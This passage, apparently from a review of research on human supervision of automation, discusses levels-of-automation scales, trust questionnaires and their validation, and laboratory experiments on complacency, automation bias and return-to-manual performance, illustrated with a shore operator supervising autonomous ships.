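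The Defense Science Board proposed that, instead of using levels, designers examine how cognitive work is divided at each rank of command, how that division changes between mission phases, and what trade-offs each choice creates elsewhere in the system. These questions are useful in a design review, but they do not provide the labels an experimenter needs to compare two arrangements.

A table like the one for ship four partly answers these objections, because it grades each function separately in each phase of the voyage and so allows a system to be at several levels at once. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipate this reply and object that adding more scales brings one closer to describing each system individually and makes it harder to generalize across systems. They also name design questions that no number of scales would answer, such as whether a nuclear crew should communicate with many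 automatic systems separately or through a single system that represents them all, and whether one operator or the whole crew should handle that communication.

Rødseth and Wennersberg reject levels of autonomy for a different reason. They point out that a ship's autopilot does the same thing in empty water and among obstacles. They call it autonomous in empty water, where nobody has to watch it, and merely automatic among obstacles, where somebody does. On this view, autonomy is either present or absent under given conditions. (They write of automation that people can "trust", but their definition requires designers to verify the system, so they mean trustworthiness.) This yes-or-no test is good for finding out when a supervisor is necessary, but it does not distinguish a supervisor's approval from a veto. Rødseth and Wennersberg bring back a short scale of "operator control modes" to describe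 what the supervisor does.

David Kaber, co-author of the 1999 scale, has defended levels as a tool for designers. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that his paper opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* on whether research methods were keeping up with automated vehicles. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, who oppose his position, Kaber concedes that experiments on levels have given inconsistent results. He still thinks the scales are handy and the best thing researchers can now offer designers, and he would not discard them before a replacement exists. He wants finer scales, backed by more data, and more attention to teamwork and trust, and he cites SAE's adoption of levels as evidence that practitioners find them useful.

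Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts poorly is not useful, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. They doubt that more detail would help if the basic concept is faulty. They also observe that the 2016 edition of SAE J3016 was tidy partly because it excluded automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both act on the car's speed or steering.

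Critics of the scales are right that wide adoption does not show that a scale predicts anything. But they and Kaber, who defends the scales, are partly arguing about different uses. Kaber's defence is weak when a designer needs to predict which level will keep operators alert, since he grants that the results conflict. Designers also use the scales to describe software to each other, and "Level 5" is an adequate way to tell a colleague that the software waits for approval, as long as both are using the same list.

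### Levels in an evaluation

A test team has much the same need as those two designers. To find out whether a shore operator does better with approval or with a veto, it can define one condition as level 5 and the other as level 6, and keep the ship, the traffic and the screens the same. The levels help another team repeat the test, but they are too coarse on their own, because a veto period of twenty seconds and one of ten minutes both count as level 6. The first team also has to record which function the level applies to, how long the operator has to respond, what the ship does if she does nothing, and who else is aboard or ashore.

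Even a complete description of a system's automation levels is not enough to predict how well an operator will supervise it. After fifty good plans in a row, the operator may let the veto period run out without checking the next plan.

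## Questionnaires, surveys and interviews on trust

A test team can ask the shore operator whether she trusts ship four's software, and her answer is more direct evidence of trust than a count of takeovers. The hard part is choosing the questions. The most cited questionnaire is a list of twelve statements that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. A 2026 survey of seafarers uses it.

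### Twelve statements from a list of words

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed their questionnaire from what people mean by the word "trust", whereas earlier questionnaires took their items from the researcher's preferred theory of trust. They described this work in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, the US Air Force report that preceded the journal article.

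Seven graduate students of linguistics or English first judged which of 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri were related to trust. The researchers dropped some words and added others from the students' own descriptions, which left 96. Next, 120 people at the university rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Some thought of trust in general, some of trust between people and some of trust in automated systems. Finally, 30 people rated the similarity of all 435 pairs that can be formed from the 15 words most closely related to trust and the 15 most opposed to it.

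Jian and colleagues sorted these 30 words into twelve groups by similarity and wrote one statement for each group. "Beware" became "I am wary of the system", and "cruel" and "harm" became a statement that the system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome. "The system is reliable" stands for a group that contains "reliability" and "honesty" but also "friendship" and "love".

The respondent rates each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five are negative: the system is deceptive, it behaves in an underhanded manner, I am suspicious of it, I am wary of it, it will do harm. The other seven are positive and cover confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust and familiarity. To get a single score, the researcher subtracts each negative rating from 8 and averages all twelve:

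$$T = \frac{1}{12}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{5}(8-r_i) + \sum_{i=6}^{12} r_i\right]$$

If the shore operator gives 2 to every negative statement and 5 to every positive one, she scores about 5.4.

Participants in these three studies rated words rather than machines they had used. Jian and colleagues called the result a proposed scale that still needed validation. They suggested an experiment in which a system's performance worsens, to see whether people's trust ratings and their reliance on the system fall together.

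### One score or two

A single score for trust and distrust makes sense only if they are opposites. Jian and colleagues concluded that they are, because words' average ratings for trust correlated at about −0.95 with their average ratings for distrust. This is good evidence that people associate words like "honesty" with trust, words like "cheat" with distrust, and hardly any word with both. But it doesn't show that a person cannot both trust and distrust the same machine.

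Suppose the operator has watched ship four for a year. She trusts its software in open water but is wary of it among fishing boats, so she gives 6 to all twelve statements and scores 4.3. A new colleague with no opinion gives 4 to every statement and scores 4.0. Their scores are nearly the same, although only the operator knows anything about the software.

Later tests support reporting two scores, one for trust and one for distrust. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) had 1,485 people observe interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and fill in the scale. A model with one underlying factor fitted the answers poorly, while a model with separate factors for trust and distrust was acceptable. Spain and colleagues had found the same two factors in 2008. However, the two factors could also arise because people tend to answer unfavourable statements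 differently from favourable ones, whatever the subject. All the distrust items are unfavourable, so the factor structure alone cannot rule this out. A test team can still report the two averages separately without extra effort, and in the example this would distinguish the wary expert from the newcomer.

### A tilt towards favourable answers

*Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that ratings on the original scale skew positive. It also found at least 100 reports that used the scale unaltered.

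The wording could produce such a tilt. "Deceptive" and "underhanded" are odd words for collision-avoidance software, and someone who thinks it mediocre may still answer "not at all". After reversal, that answer counts as the highest possible trust. If the newcomer gives 1 to those two statements and 4 to the other ten, his score rises from 4.0 to 4.5 although he still has no opinion of the software. The order of the statements may matter too, because the five negative ones come first and a respondent who has just rejected several of them may be somewhat more inclined to agree that the system is dependable.

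Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database at George Mason University (2025), which covers questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, scored the published scale at 46% because it passed 6 of their 13 checks. They found no definition of trust, no test of reliability or validity, and no explanation of how single words became full statements. The score is a little harsh on the scale's developers, who had called for validation themselves. Researchers who used the scale for two decades without validating it deserve more of the blame.

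*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable validation of the scale. In each of two studies, 270 Americans read a short story about an AI system, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that recommends phone plans. Half read a version in which the system had served the user well, and half read one in which it had not. The scale detected the difference every time. For example, scores for a medical diagnosis app averaged 4.66 in the good version and 2.66 in the bad one. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid and reliable, although they found two factors in the answers.

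They then cut it to three statements: I am confident in the system, it is reliable, and I can trust it. In a test of this short form, some participants rated a phone-plan assistant on all twelve statements, and others rated the same assistant on only the three. When the assistant had done well, the two versions gave similar averages, 5.05 and 5.22. When it had led the user into a six-month contract with poor reception, the average was 3.45 on the long version and 2.66 on the short one. The long version's average was probably higher because it includes statements about deceit, and a bad recommendation doesn't prove that the assistant was deceitful. For a supervisor whose software fails because of weak sensors, the short form seems the better choice, and she could answer it several times in a watch.

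### A scale that separates the reasons

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes a later 19-item questionnaire by Moritz Körber, written in German and available in English translation. Its subscales cover the system's reliability and competence, how well the user understands the system, the intentions of its developers, familiarity, and trust itself. Researchers can average all the items or analyse each subscale separately.

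Separate subscales help show why trust has changed. If the shore operator's score on the twelve statements drops from 5.4 to 4.4, the test team knows only that she trusts the software less. With Körber's subscales, the team could see whether she now doubts the software's competence, no longer understands its manoeuvres, or suspects that the manufacturer built it for other waters. These reasons correspond roughly to performance, process and purpose as grounds for trust, and they call for different remedies. More training might help her understand the manoeuvres, but it would be the wrong response to doubts about competence if the software really has become worse.

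Körber also separates familiarity from trust. In the older scale, "I am familiar with the system" counts towards trust like any other positive statement. Students in Jian and colleagues' first study rated familiarity as unrelated to trust, and the researchers kept the word only because older questionnaires had used it. In the second study, it was among the five words most related to trust in automated systems. But when McGrath and colleagues correlated each statement with the rest of the scale, familiarity was clearly the weakest, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.39. This makes sense, because a person can be very familiar with a system and distrust it for that reason.

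The drawback of 19 items is the time they take. An operator can answer them after a watch but hardly during one.

### Asking, observing and measuring the body

Kohn and colleagues counted 30 measures of trust in their review, and questionnaires are only one group of these. The most common measure was a scale that researchers created for their own study, often a single question about how much the participant trusted the system. Results from such scales are hard to compare across studies.

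Kohn and colleagues sorted the measures using a 1995 model of trust in organisations by Roger Mayer and colleagues. In this model, a person has a general propensity to trust and forms a view of how able, principled and well-meaning the other party is. Together these lead to trust, a willingness to depend on that party. Whether the person then acts on that trust also depends on how risky the situation looks, and the outcome changes the person's view of the other party. The measures capture different parts of this process.

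| Measure | Example with the shore operator | Part of trust captured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | She rates the software after a watch | Propensity, perceived trustworthiness, trust itself | Interrupts the task or depends on memory |
| Behaviour | A log records her takeovers and checks | Risk-taking, which here means reliance | Workload and perceived risk also change it |
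| Eye tracking | A camera records how often she looks at ship four | Trust, inferred from monitoring | Works only where a look means a check |
| Heart rate and skin conductance | Sensors record her arousal | Trust and perceived risk, mixed together | Any stress or effort changes the signal |
| Brain activity | Electrodes record her response to an error | Perceived trustworthiness and trust | Needs special equipment and is still exploratory |

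Behavioural measures of trust, such as reaction time, can easily mislead. If an operator approves a turn proposed by a ship's software within two seconds, researchers usually interpret her speed as trust. If she takes over within two seconds of an alarm, they may interpret the same speed as a lack of trust, on the theory that people who rely too heavily on automation are slow to react. Kohn and colleagues found mixed evidence for the second interpretation.

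They recommend pairing behavioural measures with self-report, so that a test team can tell the effects of trust from those of other causes, such as workload. They consider eye tracking the most established bodily measure and advise against using heart rate or skin conductance as a main measure of trust. Eye tracking would still need careful interpretation in a control room with six ships, because a glance away from ship four may mean that she trusts it or only that ship two has sounded an alarm.

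A single trust rating at the end of a watch cannot show whether trust dropped and recovered along the way. Some researchers therefore ask participants only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same, a question quick enough to repeat dozens of times in a session. Another short method, from Lee and Moray, pairs a question about trust in the automation with one about confidence in doing the task by hand. People will probably leave the automation in control when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. Asking both questions is useful with a supervisor who has not steered for a year, because she may leave software she barely trusts in charge if she has even less confidence in her own ship-handling.

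### Seafarers and a collision-avoidance assistant

Jirak and colleagues (2026) asked seafarers several of these questions in an online survey for *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*. They circulated it among students and alumni of the Antwerp Maritime Academy between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened it, 66 finished. About half of these were captains or officers of the watch, and 31 of the 62 who reported their experience had spent more than six years at sea.

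Each participant imagined being the master of a ship, called late to the bridge by an officer who was unsure about nearby traffic. They looked at chart and traffic images and wrote down what they noticed and what they would do. They then saw the same images with output from a "maritime assistant", which recommended an action and showed how much speed and rudder had counted in its decision. Jirak and colleagues had drawn this output themselves, without working software, to match the correct answers supplied by an experienced captain. They chose the assistant's name after a trial with ten seafarers, because a more technical label might cause confusion and possibly bad feeling.

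The first scenario was a simple encounter with a clear procedure, while the second was ambiguous, with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by. After each scenario, participants filled in the trust scale by Jian and colleagues, without the familiarity statement and with five answer options instead of seven. They also answered eight questions about the assistant's explanations and their own decisions.

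Trust did not differ detectably between the two scenarios (p = 0.936), though this does not prove that there was no difference. The p-value may be a reporting error, because 0.936 also appears as the scale's internal consistency in the second scenario. Jirak and colleagues also write that they reversed the positive statements so that high scores would mean more trust, but this would have made high scores mean less trust. The comparison between scenarios is unaffected as long as all the statements ended up scored in the same direction.

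The seafarers' median answer was 2 (mild disagreement) on the negative statements, such as those calling the assistant deceptive or suspicious, and 3 (the midpoint) on the positive ones, such as those calling it dependable. Jirak and colleagues describe this as moderately favourable but cautious, though "neutral" may be more accurate given the scale's known tilt.

Participants answered the eight questions about explanations less consistently than the trust scale. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of items (1 would be perfect), was 0.633 and 0.609 for these questions in the two scenarios, compared with 0.910 and 0.936 for the trust scale. A factor analysis found three separate factors, which is unsurprising because the questions cover things as different as whether the output was hard to understand and whether the participant would override it. An average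 over all eight would therefore mean very little. The individual answers are more informative. Most participants found the output easy to understand, and most said it had not changed what they intended to do.

That last answer is weak evidence of healthy independence, because the assistant was always right and the participants' own decisions were mostly correct too, so it rarely gave anyone a reason to change their decision. The study also could not test calibration, because the assistant was never wrong. Trust stayed steady across the two scenarios, which is what we would expect both from well-calibrated seafarers and from people who would trust any confident-looking output. To distinguish between them, the researchers would have needed an assistant that was sometimes wrong, and then a check on whether trust fell when it was.

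Jirak and colleagues also compared age groups, since many people expect older officers to be warier of new technology. They found no significant difference in technology anxiety or trust, although the result for trust in the ambiguous scenario came fairly close to significance (p = 0.062). With only 10 to 19 people in each age group, the survey could easily have missed a real difference. A hundred people opened the survey but did not finish it, most of them leaving within ten minutes. Those who stayed may well have been more interested in such technology, so the sample's generally positive attitude to technology may not hold for seafarers at large.

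The written comments are probably the most useful part. Participants liked the idea that the assistant could help with situation awareness, save time for deeper analysis and reassure young officers. They worried that faulty sensors or jammed and faked satellite positions would lead to bad advice, and that the assistant might cope with single encounters but not with a chain of them. Several feared over-reliance. One wrote that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and another that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic. Bainbridge had the same worry about later generations of plant supervisors. The seafarers train juniors and have some idea of how they learn, so their agreement is some evidence that skills will decay, though it does not prove it.

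### Feeling in control of a vehicle out of reach

Interviews let researchers follow up on answers, which rating scales do not. *Trust your MUM* (Schmitz and Braun, 2025) draws on 21 interviews from 2022 and 2023 about the Modifiable Underwater Mothership, a planned autonomous underwater vehicle. The interviewees were potential operators from fields such as marine research, offshore energy and ship safety, and none could have used the vehicle. The sample was not meant to be representative, so the interviews show which ideas people hold but not how common those ideas are.

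Participants said that explanations of its decisions, backup systems, reliability and evidence from testing would make the vehicle trustworthy. Some had very high standards, and one said that a mistake once a week would shatter trust. Several also cared about the people behind the vehicle, and wanted a manufacturer with a good reputation and a design team they could phone at any hour. Most trust questionnaires cover only the machine and would miss these concerns, though Körber's items on developers come close.

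The interviewees often had conflicting wishes about control. Several insisted on being able to intervene at any time, although the vehicle is most useful under Arctic ice, where no operator can reach it by radio. One pointed out that anyone who wants constant control should use a remotely operated vehicle on a cable. Another objected to carrying responsibility without full control, and a shore operator with six ships might have the same objection.

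One interviewee wanted an emergency stop whatever the degree of autonomy. He also described sending the vehicle out of communication range, where no stop signal could reach it, and still considered himself in control because he had decided to send it. Schmitz and Braun conclude that people were more willing to delegate when they kept a sense of agency, even when they could not actually intervene. When human oversight is evaluated, a supervisor may truthfully say she feels in control of a system she cannot stop, so the test team has to check the controls as well as ask about them.

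Hynnekleiv and Lützhöft (2021) drew a related distinction between acceptance, operational trust and trustworthiness, based on workshops in the HUMANE project on maritime autonomy. An officer may accept that the company will install collision-avoidance software but be unwilling to leave it unsupervised in a busy strait. Neither attitude shows how well the software works there. A survey limited to whether seafarers welcome autonomous ships measures acceptance, which is weak evidence of how a supervisor will behave on watch.

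### From answers to action

Surveys and interviews are good evidence of what people think and fear and, if the samples are large enough, of how groups differ. They can also improve later tests. For instance, the Antwerp comments suggest testing a supervisor with a faked satellite position and a chain of encounters, which an engineer who tests one encounter at a time might leave out.

Trust questionnaires are weak evidence of what a supervisor will do. Kohn and colleagues report that self-reported trust correlates with behaviour but does not match it consistently. In the studies by McGrath and colleagues, trust scores and other variables together explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use a system. But participants stated those intentions in the same sitting, by agreeing with statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation", and never followed or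 refused any real advice. The result mainly shows that people answer similar questions in similar ways. Scores can even relate to behaviour in the opposite direction from the one expected, as they did with the 1993 complacency questionnaire.

Questionnaires are even less able to measure whether a person notices faults, because she cannot report a fault she has missed. One statement that Jirak and colleagues gave their seafarers was "If my own view differed, I would override the assistant." An operator can sincerely agree with that and still let ship four run into the wooden fishing boat, because she has not seen the boat and so has no view of her own that could differ from the software's.

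## Laboratory experiments on levels, trust and failures

Experimenters can test whether people notice a fault by causing one. In the usual design, participants learn a simulated task in which automation does part of the work. The automation works properly for a while, then fails at a moment the experimenter chose. A computer records whether each participant notices, how long that takes and what they do next. A comparison group does the same task by hand or with less automation, because some faults are hard to deal with regardless of how much automation a person has had.

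In some experiments, the automation stops completely, as if the software on ship four shut down and left the operator to steer. The failure is obvious, and the experimenter measures return-to-manual performance, which is how well a person does a task after the automation that was doing it stops working. In other experiments, the automation keeps running but makes a mistake, as when ship four's software misses the wooden fishing boat. The operator's main difficulty is then noticing the mistake, and an operator who steers well after a shutdown may still fail to notice it.

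### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on unnoticed errors. In four half-hour sessions on a PC flight simulation, forty people did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The share it caught was constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

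After about 20 minutes, participants using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those using automation whose reliability varied. The difference disappeared when monitoring was the only task, so inattention seems to occur only when reliability is constant and people have other tasks.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) later reviewed a larger set of studies and found that simple practice did not eliminate complacency.

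### Out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. Participants' level of control over the decision varied by condition. When the system failed, people who had been using it were slower to decide by themselves. The slower people also had lower situation awareness, and this loss was smaller when the operator had kept more control.

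Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People have to compare alternatives to work out a route themselves, but they can accept a recommended route without comparing anything, which leaves them knowing less when the recommendations stop. This differs from complacency, because a person could watch the screen constantly and still process the information passively. If this account is right, telling the shore operator to look at ship four more often would do little for her, and she would need to make some of the ship's decisions herself.

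### Trust in a milk plant

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, studied how faults change trust. Participants ran a simulated plant that pasteurised milk. They had to heat the milk to between 70 and 85 degrees, since hotter milk burned and cooler milk was recirculated. They set the heating by hand but could leave the pump on automatic. In some sessions Muir and Moray made the pump deliver a different flow from the one it was set to, and in others they made its display show the wrong flow. Either error could be constant (10% too high) or random.

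Trust fell at any sign of incompetence, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's output. Distrust of one function of the pump spread to its other function but not to separate equipment. When people trusted the pump's automation, they used it more and monitored it less. The reduced monitoring connects trust with complacency, because it gives operators fewer chances to see the machine go wrong.

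These findings have been very influential, although the experiment had only six participants, all male engineering students. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Lee (2020) rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment twice, with twelve students each time. Trust again fell when the display was randomly wrong, from 83 to 75 out of 100 in the first replication. Faults in the pump itself had no detectable effect on overall trust, but they did affect the score, which was about 91 when the pump ran 10% high and 95 when its error was random. The students' trust was poorly calibrated because it followed the display rather than the pump's actual behavior, which determined output. The same could easily happen with a ship whose chart flickers harmlessly while its steering is slightly off.

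Lee's replications did not reproduce another finding. In the original experiment, faith that the machine would cope with future situations best predicted trust at the start, and the machine's dependability and predictability mattered later. In the replications, dependability was the best predictor at almost every point. So the idea that trust begins with a machine's purpose has less support than its frequent citation suggests.

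Lee's students also used the automatic pump about 64% of the time in the first replication and 27% in the second, compared with 12% in the original. Lee attributes this partly to people having grown used to automation since the 1980s. Bonuses may also explain some of the difference, because only the original participants could earn them. Muir and Moray found their strong link between trust and use among people who mostly ran the pump by hand.

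The second replication provides a small test of the idea that people leave a task to automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. The pump was on automatic 31% of the time when a student's trust in it was higher than their self-confidence, compared with 25% when their self-confidence was higher. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and the 90 pairs of ratings came from only ten students.

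### Three aids for the same fault

Most of these experiments varied the faults, but Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, varied how much the automation did. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, a student had to work out the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took.

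One group did all this without an aid. The second group's aid diagnosed the fault, the third's also listed what to do about it, and the fourth's carried out the whole plan once the student confirmed it. Each aid thus extended automation to a later stage of the task than the one before.

The readings on the screen stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, then appeared for ten seconds. For most faults, a student needed two to four particular readings to verify a diagnosis, so the computer's log showed whether the student had checked enough to know that the aid was right. This record is a much better measure of complacency than a missed failure, though it does not show whether skipping a check was unreasonable.

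The three aids improved performance and reduced workload by amounts that depended on the degree of automation. When the aid broke down, students who had used the most automated one had trouble doing the task manually. Complacency and automation bias appeared with all three aids and were no worse with the more automated ones. Lowering the level of automation may therefore preserve operators' ability to take over without making them less willing to accept a wrong diagnosis.

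A second experiment examined the students who followed wrong advice. Some had not opened all the readings they needed. Others had opened them, seen that they contradicted the aid, and followed the aid anyway. A third group had opened the right readings but apparently not taken them in, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". This is a problem for eye tracking, which could show that the shore operator looked at the fishing boat but not whether the operator noticed it.

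### Eighteen experiments in one table

In 2014, Onnasch, Manzey and two researchers in the United States published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They tested the hypothesis that more automation helps in normal operation but hurts more when it fails. This is called the routine-failure trade-off, or the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther.

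The experiments measured different things, such as the time to find a fault or the accuracy of a military decision, and few reported the size of their effects. The researchers therefore compared ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then again by performance. Conditions tied on performance unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

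Suppose an experiment has three aids, and people do equally well after a breakdown with the two simpler ones and significantly worse with the most automated one. The aids have ranks 1, 2 and 3 for automation and 2.5, 2.5 and 1 for performance. Kendall's tau, a correlation for rankings, compares every pair of conditions. In the version that allows for ties it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(n - t_x)(n - t_y)}}$$

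where $C$ counts the pairs in which the more automated condition did better, $D$ the pairs in which it did worse, $n$ all the pairs, and $t_x$ and $t_y$ the pairs that tie on automation and on performance. Here two of the three pairs go against automation and one is a tie, so $\tau = -2/\sqrt{3 \times 2} \approx -0.82$. The scale runs from −1 to +1. The researchers averaged the values, and every experiment counted equally whatever its size.

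| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation | Positive | Zero | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The evidence that automation helps during normal operation is solid, but the evidence that it does harm after a breakdown is weaker. Five of nine experiments found this harm, and one of the two positive values is close to zero (+0.03). The average is significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.031), which assumes in advance that automation could only do harm. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06.

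The workload result is weaker than the article suggests. The text gives p = 0.05, but the published table has a t-value of −1.284, which misses the critical value of −1.363 and corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.11. Two experiments found that people reported more workload with more automation, which is plausible if the machine gives them something new to monitor.

The situation awareness result (p = 0.049) has a different problem, which is that the measure partly mixes knowledge with reliance. The researchers counted direct tests such as SAGAT, but they also counted errors such as following wrong advice as signs that the participant had not understood the situation. Someone can follow wrong advice for other reasons, as the students in Berlin showed.

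In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, one of the clearest cases in the table, more automation went with worse performance after the breakdown and lower situation awareness (−0.84 for both), while workload did not change. Endsley and Kiris had recommended intermediate levels of automation as a compromise, but the meta-analysis found no level up to which automation brought benefits without drawbacks. Each increase also seemed to make a failure more damaging.

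### The step from analysis to action

The best-known claim in the meta-analysis is that automation is fairly safe when it only gathers and analyses information, but that the danger increases sharply when it also chooses the action. The proposed reason is that people remember what they have produced themselves better than what they are given, so an operator who still chooses the action stays more aware of the situation.

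Six of the 18 experiments compared automation on both sides of this step. The article gives their average correlation as +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance, compared with +0.51 and −0.34 overall. It looks like a dramatic difference. (The six routine values in the table in fact average +0.74, which would make the benefit slightly larger.)

However, only two of the six experiments have a return-to-manual value. The life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues has a value of −0.82, and a 2011 experiment by the same three researchers has a value of −1. Removing these two from the nine return-to-manual experiments shrinks the average effect from −0.34 to −0.17, which is no longer significant even in a one-sided test. A single research group in Berlin thus supplied about half of the overall effect and all of the evidence on breakdowns at the boundary.

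The correlation also cannot show where the drop occurs. In the example with three aids, τ is −0.82 whether performance falls at the last step or falls one step earlier and then stays level. In the life-support experiment, the problems appeared with the aid that carried out the plan, so the drop came between choosing an action and carrying it out, one step later than the claimed boundary.

Experiments on wrong advice provide better support. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. One aid indicated whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but pilots did worse with a wrong aid than with none, and the harm was greater when the aid made recommendations. Pilots followed these recommendations even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted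 them. Rovira and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern in command and control decisions.

However, in a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, also with a simulated life-support system, people whose aid had acted by itself unless they vetoed it did better after a breakdown than people whose aid had only made recommendations. They had also spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses. The veto period may have given them that time, so the result could be due to time pressure more than the level of automation.

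On this evidence, letting the shore operator choose the manoeuvre is a reasonable precaution, but the evidence is too limited to estimate how much safer she would be. Choosing every manoeuvre for six ships would also clearly add to her workload.

### Changing what people trust and check

Even if the level of automation is fixed, a company can still try to change how much operators trust the system. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) combined experiments on what raises or lowers trust. Across 30 studies that compared groups or conditions, the factors tested had an average effect on trust of 0.48 standard deviations, which is medium-sized. Characteristics of the automation (0.53) and of the person (0.49) had similar effects.

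In the 16 studies that reported correlations, trust was much more strongly related to features of the automation (0.41 on average) than to features of the person (0.16). Squared, these figures represent roughly 17% and 3% of the variation in trust. This is some reason to spend money on improving the machine before spending it on selecting trusting or sceptical staff. There were too few results to estimate the effect of the environment, which is unfortunate because the environment includes conditions such as a busy night in a control room.

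An easy way to influence trust is to tell people how the system errs. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked 70 adults recruited at a university to search sonar images for mines. For part of the time, a detection system drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. It made 17 mistakes in every 100 images. In one block these were 11 missed mines and 6 false alarms, and in another they were 5 missed mines and 12 false alarms. The researchers told half the participants the false-alarm rate beforehand.

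Informed participants trusted the system more. Their willingness to report a mine hardly changed when the system gave more false alarms, while uninformed participants became more willing to report one. But informed participants were no better at telling mines from rocks. With some practice and no help, participants got 84% of the images right, compared with 81% or 82% with the system. The information raised trust in a system that wasn't helping, so it is hard to call the higher trust better calibrated. The printed instructions also seem to have the trade-off backwards, since the version for the high-alarm group says the system might detect fewer mines, but this may be only an error in the article.

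Half the images contained a mine, so any detector's alarms would be correct more often than if mines were rare. In the high-alarm block, 45 of the system's 57 boxes contained a real mine. If only one image in a hundred had a mine, only about one in 27 of the same system's alarms would be correct, and operators might react very differently to being told its false-alarm rate.

Letting people experience failures may work better than describing failures to them. Manzey and colleagues summarise two experiments from 2008 with the life-support simulation, each with 24 participants. In both, the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, which 21% of participants followed in one experiment and 75% in the other. Most of these participants had not checked the diagnosis properly. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more.

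The 75% comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008). Some trainees in the study had experienced the aid missing a fault, while others had only been told that it might fail. The first group later relied less on the alarms and overlooked fewer faults, but they were just as likely as the others to accept a wrong diagnosis. The training seems to have taught them about one kind of failure without making them more careful in general. A shore operator who has practised with undetected boats may scan the chart for them and still approve a bad turn, so her training needs to include bad turns too.

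In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether they had seen it fail before. Experiencing a failure changed people's behaviour more than a period of reliable operation did. A participant who has already caught one planted fault therefore no longer fairly represents a supervisor who has never seen one.

### People overseeing AI

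Recent experiments use the same basic design with image recognition and other AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes handover, where a person takes over from the system, from error detection, where the person spots bad output and decides whether to override it. The most demanding goal is synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone. The paper cites a 2025 study by Rieger and colleagues as evidence that overseers can miss the system's errors and introduce their own.

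The errors an overseer adds matter most when the system is good. If a system makes 5 mistakes in 100 decisions, and an overseer corrects 3 of them but also wrongly overrides 4 of the 95 correct decisions, the total rises to 6. An overseer has to intervene very sparingly to improve on a system that is nearly always right, at least if all mistakes are equally serious. On a ship they aren't, since a needless turn usually does much less harm than a collision.

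*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a 2024 face-matching experiment, shows how hard synergy is to reach. Participants compared faces with the help of a simulated recognition system, which made them more accurate. Those who trusted the system gained more but were also more likely to endorse its mistakes. On average, both those who trusted it and those who didn't were less accurate than the system alone. Nearly half of the participants (46.3%) at least matched the system's accuracy, though anyone could do so by always agreeing with it.

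One possible remedy is to show the reasoning behind the advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a 2024 experiment, this helped people accept good advice, reject bad advice and make correct decisions faster. Showing them the system's confidence in each piece of advice had no net effect. They relied less on low-confidence advice, but this meant rejecting good advice as well as bad.

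*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) studies a simulated aid for avoiding collisions at sea, varying the aid's transparency and reliability and the difficulty of the encounters. The aid recommends actions, whereas most earlier research on these factors used aids that only made a diagnosis. If the step from analysis to action matters as much as some researchers think, results from diagnostic aids may not hold for aids that recommend actions.

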